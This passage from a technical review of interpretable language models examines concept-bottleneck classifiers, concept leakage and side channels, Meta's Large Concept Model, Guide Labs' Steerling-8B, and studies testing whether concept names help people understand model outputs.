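The program starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time. In each round, it looks for training texts that it classifies badly and that have similar concept scores. With only the concepts "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality", for example, a three-star review that praises both but complains of a limited menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. The program shows such cases to GPT-4, which proposes a concept that would separate them, such as "Menu Variety". The program keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of 100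 training texts. It stops after 30 rounds, so a list has at most 30 concepts.

Each concept has a question, possible answers and instructions for choosing among them. To classify a new text, GPT-4 answers each question and identifies the passage that supports its answer. A positive answer is scored +1, a negative one −1, and "uncertain" or "not applicable" 0. A linear model then multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results, as in the hospital example.

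Ludan and colleagues tested the system on 12 collections, most with 250 training texts and 250 test texts. The table shows averages. For the three collections where the system predicts a rating, the figure is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Model | Sentiment categories (3 collections), accuracy | Ratings (3 collections), error | Other tasks (6 collections), accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
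| Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts | 64.3% | 1.781 | 49.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 1.123 | 67.1% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 0.866 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with up to ten examples | 84.0% | 0.783 | 76.5% |
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 0.671 | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.593 | 82.3% |

GPT-4 alone is the closest baseline here to the same system without a bottleneck, but the comparison is uneven because the bottleneck model was trained on 250 labelled texts and GPT-4 was given at most ten. Nearly all of the bottleneck model's lead on sentiment categories comes from one collection of poems, where it scored 80.0% and GPT-4 scored 62.8%. On the other two collections, the two models scored within a percentage point of each other.

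The bottleneck did worst at detecting fake news, where it got 75.5% right, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4 and 95.0% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the task does not divide into separate concepts whose effects add up. Whether a claim is factual may depend on when someone made it, and in a weighted sum one concept cannot change the meaning of another. GPT-4's concept scores also matched human judgements much less often on fake news than on restaurant reviews.

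The visible concepts showed that, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, the system relied on concepts such as "Hypothesis Truthfulness", which concern only one of the two sentences. Earlier researchers had found that models can do well on this dataset by exploiting that kind of shortcut. A developer could delete the concept and retrain the linear layer, but Ludan and colleagues leave human editing to future work. Their results measure how much accuracy the system keeps with the bottleneck and don't test how well edits work.

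The list also explains only the last step, because nobody can inspect how GPT-4 decides whether a menu counts as varied. For this reason, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, do not regard the system as a concept bottleneck in the strict sense. The system is also expensive to run, since the number of GPT-4 calls per text grows with the number of concepts.

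### Adding a concept layer to an existing encoder

*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) puts the concepts inside a working encoder. It builds on comparing a text's vector with the vectors of Wikipedia category names, but makes the encoder use the resulting scores.

They cut the encoder between two of its layers and run the name of each category through the part before the cut. This gives one direction per concept, scaled to length 1. For a new text with the vector v at that point, the concept layer calculates

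scores = Mv

v′ = M⁺ × scores

Each row of the matrix M is one concept's direction, so each score is the dot product of v with that direction. The pseudo-inverse M⁺ turns the scores back into a vector, v′. If the concept directions are linearly independent, v′ is the shortest vector that has exactly those scores. The rest of the encoder receives only v′, so any information in v that the scores don't capture is lost. To compensate, the researchers train the later layers to imitate the original encoder. They keep the earlier layers frozen because retraining them would change what the scores measure.

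The experiment used MiniLM, whose vectors have 384 entries, with 100 concepts and a cut before the last layer. One version used a general list of concepts, and another a list chosen for each dataset. Every version had a new classifier trained on the encoder's output. All figures are percentages.

| | AG News (news topics) | Yelp (positive or negative reviews) | DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) |
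|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, accuracy | 91.63 | 90.78 | 98.25 |
| General concepts, accuracy | 91.78 | 90.44 | 98.39 |
| Concepts chosen for the dataset, accuracy | 91.86 | 90.84 | 98.32 |
| Concepts chosen for the dataset, agreement with original | 95.89 | 94.43 | 98.80 |

Computing through 100 concepts barely reduced accuracy on these tasks. Accuracy fell more when Bidusa and Markovitch kept the classifier they had trained on the original encoder. On Yelp, it fell to 89.50% with the dataset's own concepts and 87.66% with the general ones.

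As in Simhi and Markovitch's classification test, the accuracy figures don't measure whether the names are right, because any other 100 independent directions that span the same space would give exactly the same predictions. Only an edit can distinguish one set of directions from another, because it changes a single score.

Bidusa and Markovitch tried such an edit on Yelp. They imagined a user who doesn't care about cost, and scaled down the "Economy" score. The classifier then changed some reviews from negative, the correct label, to positive, including one whose author objected to paying $11 for a cocktail of six shrimp. This fits the concept's name, but they give only a few examples, and don't report how many reviews changed or whether complaints about rude staff changed as well. The same examples could appear if reducing the score pushed every review towards "positive". Reducing a few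 unrelated scores by the same amount would help rule this out.

Overlapping concepts make edits harder to interpret. The Yelp list includes both "Economy" and "Trade". Suppose that "Economy" has the direction (1, 0), "Trade" has (0.6, 0.8), and a review has the vector (2, 1). The review then scores 2 for both concepts. If a user sets "Economy" to 0 and the "Trade" score stays at 2, the vector must become (0, 2.5). The edit removes the first number, as intended, but also raises the second from 1 to 2.5. And because the "Trade" score hasn't changed, the later layers might still detect the complaint about prices through it.

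### Information hidden in the scores

Leakage is information that reaches the output through concept scores but isn't described by the concepts' names. *Scaling inherently interpretable language models* gives the example of a score labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The score's effect on the output can be measured, but its label describes only part of the information it contains.

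Suppose a network scores messages for "past tense" and "present tense", and a linear classifier uses the two scores to decide whether a message is urgent. Tense has nothing to do with urgency in these messages. If the network learns the concepts and the classification together, it might still produce these scores:

| Message | Past tense | Present tense | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, urgent | 0.92 | 0.12 | 1.04 |
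| Past, routine | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Present, urgent | 0.12 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Present, routine | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Each score gives the correct tense when rounded to 0 or 1. But the classifier can also correctly classify every message as urgent or not by checking whether the two scores add up to more than 1, because their second decimal place encodes urgency. All the information passes through the named scores, so the list is complete in the sense used here, but it misleads anyone who takes the names literally.

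Leakage also makes edits unreliable. Someone checking the second message might correct its past-tense score from 0.88 to 1, since the message is clearly in the past tense. The sum becomes 1.08, and the program now labels a routine message urgent.

Rounding the scores is one way to measure leakage. In this example, the rounded scores always add up to 1, so the classifier can only guess. In a real system, the drop in accuracy after rounding gives only a rough idea of how much the classifier relied on hidden detail, because some detail is legitimate. A score of 0.6, for example, may reflect real doubt about the tense. Replacing the predicted scores with labels from human annotators is a stricter check.

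Text Bottleneck Models leave little room for this kind of leakage, since their scores can only be −1, 0 or 1. But GPT-4 might still give a glowing review +1 for menu variety even if the reviewer never mentions the menu. Ludan and colleagues use "leakage" differently, to mean that a concept directly performs the task. A concept such as "overall sentiment" would predict very accurately whether a review is positive, but it wouldn't explain why. When they judged the concepts, they found this fault in 15% of them on average.

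### Side channels

Leakage is more tempting for a network when its concepts leave out something the task requires. A designer can relieve the pressure with a side channel, an extra connection that carries unnamed information around the concept layer. In the hospital example, the formula would become

output = 2 × past tense − 3 × request − 1 × deadline − 0.5 + r

where r is a number that another network computes directly from the dense vector. Accuracy should recover, because r can correct any mistake the concepts make. But if r is 3 for sentence A, setting past tense to 0 gives an output of 2.5 instead of −0.5, and the message stays under "done". The user can see that r prevented the change, but not what r stands for. S3BERT's unnamed residual block has the same drawback.

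Bhan and colleagues use a side channel during training and then remove it. They start from a working classifier. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, lists the topics of each training text, and a program groups similar topics into broader concepts. For each concept, the program subtracts the average vector of texts without the concept from the average vector of texts with it. It uses this difference as a direction to estimate how much the concept matters to the original classifier, and adds concepts to the bottleneck in order of importance.

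After each addition, the program measures how much the model still relies on the side channel:

side-channel share = |r| / (|r| + Σᵢ |aᵢcᵢ|)

Here cᵢ is the score of concept i and aᵢ is its weight. If r contributes 1 and two concepts contribute 3 and −2, r's share is 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. When the average share stops falling, the researchers treat the list as complete. They choose the version with the lowest share and remove the side channel.

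The table shows the results for BERT. Concept detection is the F1 score for predicting which concepts a text contains, using Gemma's labels as the reference. All figures except the number of concepts are out of 100.

| | AG News | DBpedia | Medical abstracts | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, accuracy | 91.0 | 99.4 | 62.7 | 91.7 |
| With the concept bottleneck, accuracy | 90.6 | 99.3 | 57.5 | 90.6 |
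| Number of concepts | 11 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Concept detection | 62.8 | 60.8 | 51.1 | 52.5 |

On three of the four collections, the loss is about a point or less, with lists short enough to read in seconds. On medical abstracts, it is 5.2 points, or 4.0 with the larger network DeBERTa. The thirteen medical concepts are evidently not complete in a strong sense. The stopping rule only detects when adding concepts stops reducing the side channel's share, which can happen long before the share reaches zero.

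The DBpedia result raises a different doubt. The model sorts texts into 14 categories with 99.3% accuracy, even though it detects the ten concepts it uses with an F1 score of only 60.8. One explanation is leakage, where the concept scores carry extra information about the category. Bhan and colleagues trained the scores and the classification together, which encourages this. The other explanation is that Gemma's labels are poor and the network's scores are better than the F1 score suggests. Rounding the scores would help distinguish these explanations. Bhan and colleagues claim that their training method avoids leakage, but none of their four measures (accuracy, concept detection, number of concepts and variety of concepts) tests for it directly.

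Bhan and colleagues' experiments with edited texts also give reason to distrust some concept names. In one case, changing the word "stock" to "man" moved a news story from "Business" to "Sport". The accompanying concept changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials", although "man" is neither an acronym nor a set of initials. In the same model, the word "internet" helped to activate the financial concept. Bhan and colleagues present the "stock" example as evidence that the concepts can reveal a model's poor understanding. That is fair, but a reader who saw only the label "Acronyms/initials" would have been misled about the text.

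De Santis and colleagues' Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models also output a weighted sum of concept scores, but a network uses dense vectors to calculate each concept's weight separately for every text. The same concept can therefore count for a prediction in one text and against it in another, which is impossible in a Text Bottleneck Model. The user sees the exact sum for each prediction, but not why the weights differ between texts. Two messages could both score 1 for past tense and get weights of 2 and −2 because of differences in their dense vectors, so the weights can act as a side channel even though every term in the sum has a name.

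### Meta's Large Concept Model

A classifier needs only enough concepts to choose among a few categories, but a system that writes text has to get every word right. Meta's Large Concept Model writes text, but the "concepts" it predicts are SONAR's dense sentence vectors, which SONAR's decoder turns back into words.

The main difficulty is that many different sentences could come next. Barrault and colleagues first trained a version to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the actual vector of the next sentence. Suppose sentences with the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) are equally likely. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is (1.5, 1.5, 2), halfway between them, and the decoder may turn this into a sentence that matches neither.

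Other versions use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to the real next vector, and the network learns to remove it using the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, so it arrives at one plausible sentence instead of an average. One version uses a single network to read the earlier sentences and remove the noise, while another divides the work between two networks. A further group of models replaces each vector with a combination of entries from fixed tables, which makes predicting a sentence more like choosing from a vocabulary.

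Among the versions with 1.6 billion parameters, the diffusion ones wrote better stories than the others, and the one trained on squared distance did worst. An ordinary token-predicting model of the same size did slightly better than the diffusion versions. Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion version with seven billion parameters, which compared well with other language models of about that size at summarising, including in languages other than English.

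Because the numbers in dense sentence vectors have no names, nobody could predict how changing one would alter the next sentence. The decoder can show which sentence a vector represents, but the user is about to read that sentence anyway, and decoding it doesn't show why the model chose it. The layers that predict the vector are as opaque as those of any other language model. They have no concept bottleneck, even though their output is called a "concept".

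### How Steerling-8B divides up a prediction

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters, and part of its computation is labeled with names. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. The results below are the company's own measurements.

No existing list of concepts was large enough to train such a model, so Guide Labs built one. A language model tagged 44 million passages with about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups, leaving more than 33,000 concepts. The company then trained a smaller network to label the whole training collection of about 11 billion passages. Steerling learned from these labels which concepts each passage contains.

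Just before it chooses a token, an ordinary language model has a dense vector h, and the dot product of h with each token's own vector determines how likely that token is. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The part k is a sum of the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its score. The part u does the same with about three times as many concepts that the model discovered for itself and that came without names. The remainder r is whatever is left. If w is the vector of a token, its score splits in the same way:

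h · w = k · w + u · w + r · w

Each named concept's contribution to each token can therefore be calculated exactly. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", and "Small Number Representations", which is harder to connect to the question.

The program calculates r by subtracting k and u from h, so the three parts always add up exactly to the original vector, even if the concepts are meaningless. Unlike the bottlenecks in the classifiers, this layer does not limit the information that passes through, because r carries everything the concepts miss. Guide Labs discourages the model from relying on r by randomly dropping it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% in the last stage.

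To measure how well this works, *Scaling inherently interpretable language models* compares the sizes of the three contributions:

concept contribution = (|k · w| + |u · w|) / (|k · w| + |u · w| + |r · w|)

Steerling averages 0.876, but this figure counts unnamed concepts along with named ones, so it doesn't measure how much of each prediction people can read. It would be the same if the named concepts contributed 10% and the unnamed ones 77.6%. Contributions can also cancel out. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the remainder 1, the measure is 0.9, although the token's score is only 2 and the remainder supplies half of it.

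Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder, r, in a smaller model. This raised the concept contribution to 1 by definition but made the model much worse at predicting text. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, while guessing would give 25%. Like the designers of classifiers, the company had to choose between accuracy and a complete list, and it kept r. Even the discovered concepts did not make up for the accuracy lost without it.

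The concept names scored fairly well when a language model rated a sample of them, from 1 to 5, on how well they matched the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most. The average was 3.77. This tests whether the direction promotes suitable words, but not whether the concept is active only in suitable texts.

### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs claims that its concept layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of model size, whereas critics of interpretable models often expect the loss to grow with size. To test its claim, the company trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer and fitted curves relating each model's error to training compute.

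The offset is in the exponents of these curves, so the gap in performance changes with scale. For models that predict one token at a time, error is roughly proportional to C^−0.060 without concepts and C^−0.070 with them, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by about 0.87 without concepts and 0.85 with them. Taken literally, this means that models with concepts catch up as they grow. Guide Labs attributes part of this to the concept list being the same size in every model. The list takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which makes them unusually bad and the improvement look steep, but only about 4% in Steerling.

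The steep trend did not continue up to Steerling. A straight-line extension of it predicted an error of about 2.25, but the actual error was 2.72. A more flexible curve, which allows for some error that no amount of computation can remove, predicted 2.61. This was slightly too low but close, even though Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models used to fit the curve.

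Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling with open models from other developers, which used between two and 16 times as much computation. Steerling came within about 10% of their average benchmark score, so a model with a concept layer can be reasonably competitive. But the comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their training data, their training methods and how they generate text. Measuring that effect would require training the same eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer.

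### Steering a language model by its concepts

Lowering a concept's score in Steerling would have no effect if the program then recalculated the remainder r, which would grow to make up the difference. To steer the model, Guide Labs instead adds a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors at several layers, which should push the text towards that concept.

The company first tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, using a version of the model from late in the main stage of training. For each concept, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the result two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low. For comparison, the company also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering.

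| Method | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Concept's direction added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Adding a concept's direction clearly brought the concept into the text, which is better evidence that the names are accurate than any label. But it made the text less fluent, and describing the concept in the prompt worked better overall. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own score stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added the direction. Guide Labs concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such additions because its training included none.

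The paper therefore added short training phases that pushed the model towards a concept and rewarded it for activating that concept's score. A second reward went to tokens that are unusually common in passages with the concept. In a trial run, this raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly through better fluency, and left ordinary benchmark results roughly unchanged.

This training makes the controls more useful but weaker as evidence about how the model works. Before the training, a successful push was evidence that Steerling already used the direction to express the concept. Afterwards, success may only show that the model has learned to respond to the push, and the named directions could still play a small part when nobody is steering. A better test would be to find texts where a named concept makes a large contribution, remove only that contribution while holding r fixed,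 and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

Suppressing a concept can also have side effects. Guide Labs found that subtracting a concept about academic and commercial publishing made words such as "ISBN" and "Publisher" less likely, as intended, but made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Those words had pointed away from the publishing direction, so removing it raised their scores. The company therefore applies the subtraction only to words that the concept favours. This prevents the odd results, but it removes only the part of the direction's effect that matches the concept's name.

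## Studies with people on whether named concepts help

Researchers need participants to find out whether a concept's name helps people, but not to measure how the concept's score affects a model's output. Most studies with participants have tested whether people recognise the concepts or agree with the labels, and far fewer have tested whether the concepts help people understand the model.

### What participants can be asked to do

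The examples below use the hospital program that sorts messages into "done" and "to do".

| Task | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the intruder | Find the odd one out among four messages that activate a concept and one that doesn't | Whether the texts have something recognisable in common |
| Write or rate a label | Rate how well "request" fits a set of messages | Whether the label is readable |
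| Choose between explanations | Say which of two concept lists is better | Whether an explanation is plausible |
| Score a concept | Decide whether a message contains a request | Whether the model's concept scores are correct |
| Predict the output | Say whether the program will file a message under "done" | Whether the person understands the model |
| Find an error | Say which concept score made the program misfile a message | Whether the person can use that understanding |

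People can do well on the first four tasks even if the model doesn't use the concept, but they could predict its mistakes only if they had learned about the model itself.

Chang and colleagues introduced the intruder test in 2009. As Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues explain in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), participants see five items, four of which are related according to the representation being tested, and try to pick out the fifth. The more often they succeed, the more interpretable researchers consider the representation. Guessing would succeed one time in five. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) used a version with images. Its 72 participants also chose an image that belonged with four others and named concepts in one or two words. They could write "no pattern" instead of a name,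 which was useful because people can often invent a name for an arbitrary group.

A preference test is easier to run but shows less, because people could prefer the less faithful of two concept lists. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) used such a test, in which 23 people compared pairs of five-concept lists. Both lists in a pair described the same image.

Hase and Bansal (2020) evaluated explanations using forward simulation, in which participants predict a model's output. This directly tests one thing an explanation is supposed to help people do, but the results depend heavily on which examples participants see and what information accompanies them.

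The choice of participants also matters. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students tried a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder units. All of them had taken part in language-model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. In one example of the tool's use, a user looking for superhero units tests a related unit on new inputs and finds that it responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules. Testing new inputs is a good way to catch a misleading label, but someone without the students' background might not think to do it.

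### Rating Steerling's concept names

Guide Labs used a language model to name the concepts in Steerling-8B's library. The language model could have given fluent names to meaningless groups of texts. *Scaling inherently interpretable language models* reports a two-phase study that tested for this.

In the first phase, nine people looked at lists of words associated with 100 concepts. A program ranked the words by

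lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which compares how common word w is in passages tagged with concept c and in all passages. If "nurse" makes up 2% of the words in the tagged passages and 0.1% of the words overall, its lift is 20. Participants saw only the words, without the concept's name or any of the passages. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept.

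The average rating was 3.52. Participants recognised a concept from the words alone in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. They were unanimous on only 53% of the concepts when judging whether the list was coherent.

The second phase covered 34 of the concepts. Eight people rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written themselves.

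| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Participants in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 | 205 |
| A deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The low ratings for the wrong names show that participants did not accept just any plausible name. The language model's names also beat the human ones, but the model had the advantage of naming each concept from dozens of descriptive tags, while the participants had only a list of words.

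Eight people produced all 1,025 ratings, so treating the ratings as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. One generous rater or one easy concept could affect many of them. Guide Labs therefore used a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates such effects separately:

log-odds(rating ≤ k) = τₖ − η

Here τₖ is a threshold for each point on the scale, and η adds up the effects of the type of name, the rater, the concept, the rating occasion and the individual name. In this model, the estimated odds of a high rating were 2.38 times as great for the language model's names as for the human ones (95% interval 1.23 to 4.01). The raw ratings give a similar ratio of about 2.2. The language model's names received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings (odds of about 3.8 to 1), and the human names in 63% (about 1.7 to 1).

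Guide Labs also ran a power analysis, which estimates how often a study of a given size would detect a difference. The estimate was above 99% with only about 20 fully rated concepts. The simulation assumed that the true difference was as large as the one observed, so it adds little independent support. A rough calculation based on the mixed model's wide interval suggests that a repeat of the study would find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time.

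The sample can't give an average for the whole library either, because it included ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from all the others combined. Science makes up 38% of the library's concepts but only 10% of the sample. Some concepts also need expert knowledge that participants may not have had.

Participants never saw Steerling's output. Their ratings show that the concept names suit the words in the tagged passages, which is evidence of readability. Steerling's score for a concept could still depend on something other than what the name describes, or have little effect on the text Steerling generates.

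### Checking the scores in Text Bottleneck Models

Text Bottleneck Models classify a text using a short list of concepts that GPT-4 generates and scores. Ludan and colleagues evaluated the concepts and their scores separately.

Three of the researchers rated the concepts for six collections of texts and settled disagreements by majority vote. They found 1% of the concepts irrelevant to the task, 6% too subjective and 9% at least as hard to judge as the task itself. Redundancy was the most common fault, at 25%. They were rating their own system, so the low share of irrelevant concepts would be more convincing if outsiders had done the rating.

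To check GPT-4's scores, Ludan and colleagues recruited outside volunteers from a graduate AI class of 98 students, who could earn extra credit by answering the same concept questions as GPT-4. The table shows how closely GPT-4's answers matched theirs for the middle-ranking concept in each collection.

| | Restaurant reviews | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students' | 0.814 | 0.317 |
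| Identical answers | 89.3% | 54.9% |

These results are more direct evidence about the model than label ratings are, because the classifier calculates its output from these scores alone. If GPT-4 marks a restaurant's service as good and the students agree, the explanation is correct about that concept. A reader can usually trust such scores on restaurant reviews.

The fake-news scores are much less reliable. One difficult concept was "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 labeled a text as fact-checkable even though it had no access to outside sources. However, some of the mismatches between GPT-4 and the students could reflect disagreement among the students, perhaps because the questions were unclear. Ludan and colleagues recorded the human answer as "uncertain" whenever there was no clear majority.

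Neither evaluation asked people to predict the classifier's output. Anyone given the concept scores and weights could calculate that output exactly. A more useful test would be whether people who had studied the concepts and their weights could predict how the model would classify a new review, or identify which score had caused an error.

The same gap exists for Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models, which calculate new concept weights for each text. In *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024) measure how accurate the predictions and concepts are, how much correcting the concepts improves accuracy, and how strongly each concept affects the output. None of these measures requires participants, so they can show that a correction would help, but not that a person would know which concept to correct.

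### Predicting a classifier's output from word clouds

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, asked people to predict a text model's output. Their system, CLVQ-VAE, replaces each word's vector at a lower layer of a classifier with an entry from a fixed table, then uses the entries to reconstruct the vectors at a higher layer. Words that share an entry form an unnamed concept, which people see as a word cloud.

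The researchers chose 19 sentences from film reviews and made a word cloud for the most influential word in each. Fourteen participants saw the clouds without the sentences. For each cloud, they guessed whether the model had classified the sentence as positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers also made word clouds with an earlier method that groups similar word vectors into clusters.

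| | Clustering | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's output | 54.1% | 78.2% |
| Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. If positive and negative guesses were equally common, a kappa of 0.86 would mean that two participants gave the same answer about 93% of the time, and one of 0.59 would mean about 80%.

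To prevent people from scoring well just by recognising a review's true sentiment, the researchers chose sentences so that the model was wrong on about half of them. If the model had been right on 90% of them, someone who always recognised the true sentiment would have matched its output 90% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. With the chosen sentences, that person would match it only about half the time, so the 78.2% for CLVQ-VAE must reflect something about the model's own classification.

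The main weakness is that the study used only 19 sentences. Participants mostly gave the same answers to the same clouds, so adding more participants would provide little new information. Scores of 78.2% and 54.1% correspond to about 15 and 10 correct sentences out of 19, a difference of about five. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small.

The study also used only film reviews, on which CLVQ-VAE did well in automatic tests. With the RoBERTa network, a probe predicted a review's sentiment with only 7.8% accuracy after CLVQ-VAE's concept was removed, compared with 62.7% after the concept from clustering was removed. Clustering did better on toxic comments, where accuracy was 56.3% after removing its concept and 64.6% after removing CLVQ-VAE's. Participants might therefore have found CLVQ-VAE's word clouds less helpful for toxic comments.

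A word cloud can also reveal the model's answer but not its reasons. If the cloud consists of words such as "wonderful" and "superb", a participant will guess "positive" but won't learn why the model misread a sarcastic review. Named concepts can do the same. When Ludan and colleagues built their restaurant classifier five times, the two most accurate versions both included concepts that revealed the rating, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality".

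Participants saw no sentences, so the study also doesn't show whether a word cloud adds anything for someone who can read the text, as a person checking a real classifier normally can.

### Confidence and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible explanation could make people trust a system for the wrong reasons. The clustering results provide some evidence of this. Participants matched the model's output barely more often than a coin toss would, yet their average confidence was 6 out of 10 and they agreed with one another fairly often. Several people can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same misleading word cloud, so their agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

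Other results are more encouraging. CLVQ-VAE raised both confidence and accuracy, which suggests that people can respond to better explanations and not just to convincing ones. Steerling's raters also rejected most of the wrong names. The language model's names had a smaller advantage over human names on word lists that people had found incoherent (0.22 points) than on the clearest lists (0.52 points). If the model's names were merely fluent, their advantage should have been just as large on the incoherent lists, which had little real meaning to capture.

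None of these figures measures trust in a model directly. Participants in the word-cloud study rated their confidence in their own guesses, and the average confidence for each method doesn't show whether they were more confident when they were right. A person who is 90% confident about every answer and correct on 78% of them could be unable to tell which answers to doubt.

A better experiment would show the same messages to three groups of people. One group would see only the messages, another would also see the model's real concept list for each message, and a third would see each message with a plausible list from a different message with the same predicted label. All three groups would predict the model's output for a mix of correctly filed and misfiled messages, then say which messages they would check by hand.

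If the real list helped people understand the model, the second group should predict better than the first. If the third group became more confident without predicting better, that would be evidence that plausible labels alone raise confidence. Matching the predicted labels would also help separate useful reasons from clues that just reveal the answer. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

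### Scores used instead of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. Trifonov and colleagues adapted topic coherence, a measure originally developed for lists of words. For each dimension of a sentence vector, a program takes the ten sentences with the highest values and averages the similarity of all 45 pairs:

coherence = (1/45) Σ sim(xₚ, x_q)

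One similarity measure divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "the". "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" score 1, although the roles are reversed. The paraphrase "The physician received the nurse's thanks" shares only "nurse" with the first sentence, out of six distinct words, so it scores 0.17. Another measure uses distances between word vectors, which gives credit for related words such as "doctor" and "physician" but still doesn't compare roles.

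On image captions, this second kind of score, where higher is better, averaged −3.12 for random pairs of sentences, −3.00 for the dimensions of a dense vector and −2.86 for the sparsest vectors. This suggests that sparse dimensions are easier to interpret, but one sparse method scored between −3.25 and −3.29, below random pairs.

Trifonov and colleagues compared the scores with their own reading of the sentences. A dimension that clearly picked out sentences about things lying on other things scored −2.32, one that mostly picked out sentences about parked vehicles scored −2.83, and one with no obvious meaning scored −3.12. They also found that sentences with long identical openings score well, so a high score may reflect repeated wording. Earlier research found that topic coherence agrees well with human judgements of word lists, but that does not establish the same for groups of sentences.

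Language models are now a common substitute for human raters. The table compares the evidence for the different scores.

| Automatic score | What it measures | Evidence of agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Topic coherence | Similarity of the sentences that activate a dimension most | The researchers' own reading of selected dimensions |
| GPT-4's concept scores in Ludan and colleagues | What a text says about a concept | Median correlation of 0.814 on restaurant reviews and 0.317 on fake news |
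| Mistral's ratings in *Scaling inherently interpretable language models* | Whether a tag or concept is present in a passage | On 50 passages, people's ratings followed the same pattern but were about 0.4 points higher |
| Number of shared yes answers | Length of an explanation | None reported |

With the same procedure, GPT-4's ratings matched people's closely on restaurant reviews but poorly on fake news. A single validation therefore isn't enough, and researchers would need to check a language model's ratings on the kinds of concepts they plan to use.

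Guide Labs argues that its automatic ratings are, if anything, too low, because people gave higher ratings. But a difference in averages does not show how often people and the language model agreed about a particular concept. The company also used the same model, Mistral-Small, to write the tags, name the concepts and rate the results, so the ratings might miss the model's mistakes. And it counted a rating of 2 out of 5 as a success, although the instructions define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related". By that standard, 97.5% of the tags succeeded, but their average rating was 3.62.

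Participants in the study judged words from tagged passages, not the tokens that Steerling's directions promote. The study therefore doesn't directly validate the language model's ratings of how well concept names match those tokens, since a name could fit the passage words well and the tokens badly. People would have to rate the same lists of tokens to check whether those ratings are reliable.

Cognitive load, the number of shared yes answers, is the least tested of these scores. Oda and colleagues call for a fuller human evaluation. Participants could be given the same two texts with either the full list of shared questions or the shorter list of general ones, and predict whether changing a particular detail would raise or lower the similarity score. Their accuracy and the time they took would show whether the shorter list is easier to use or just quicker to read.
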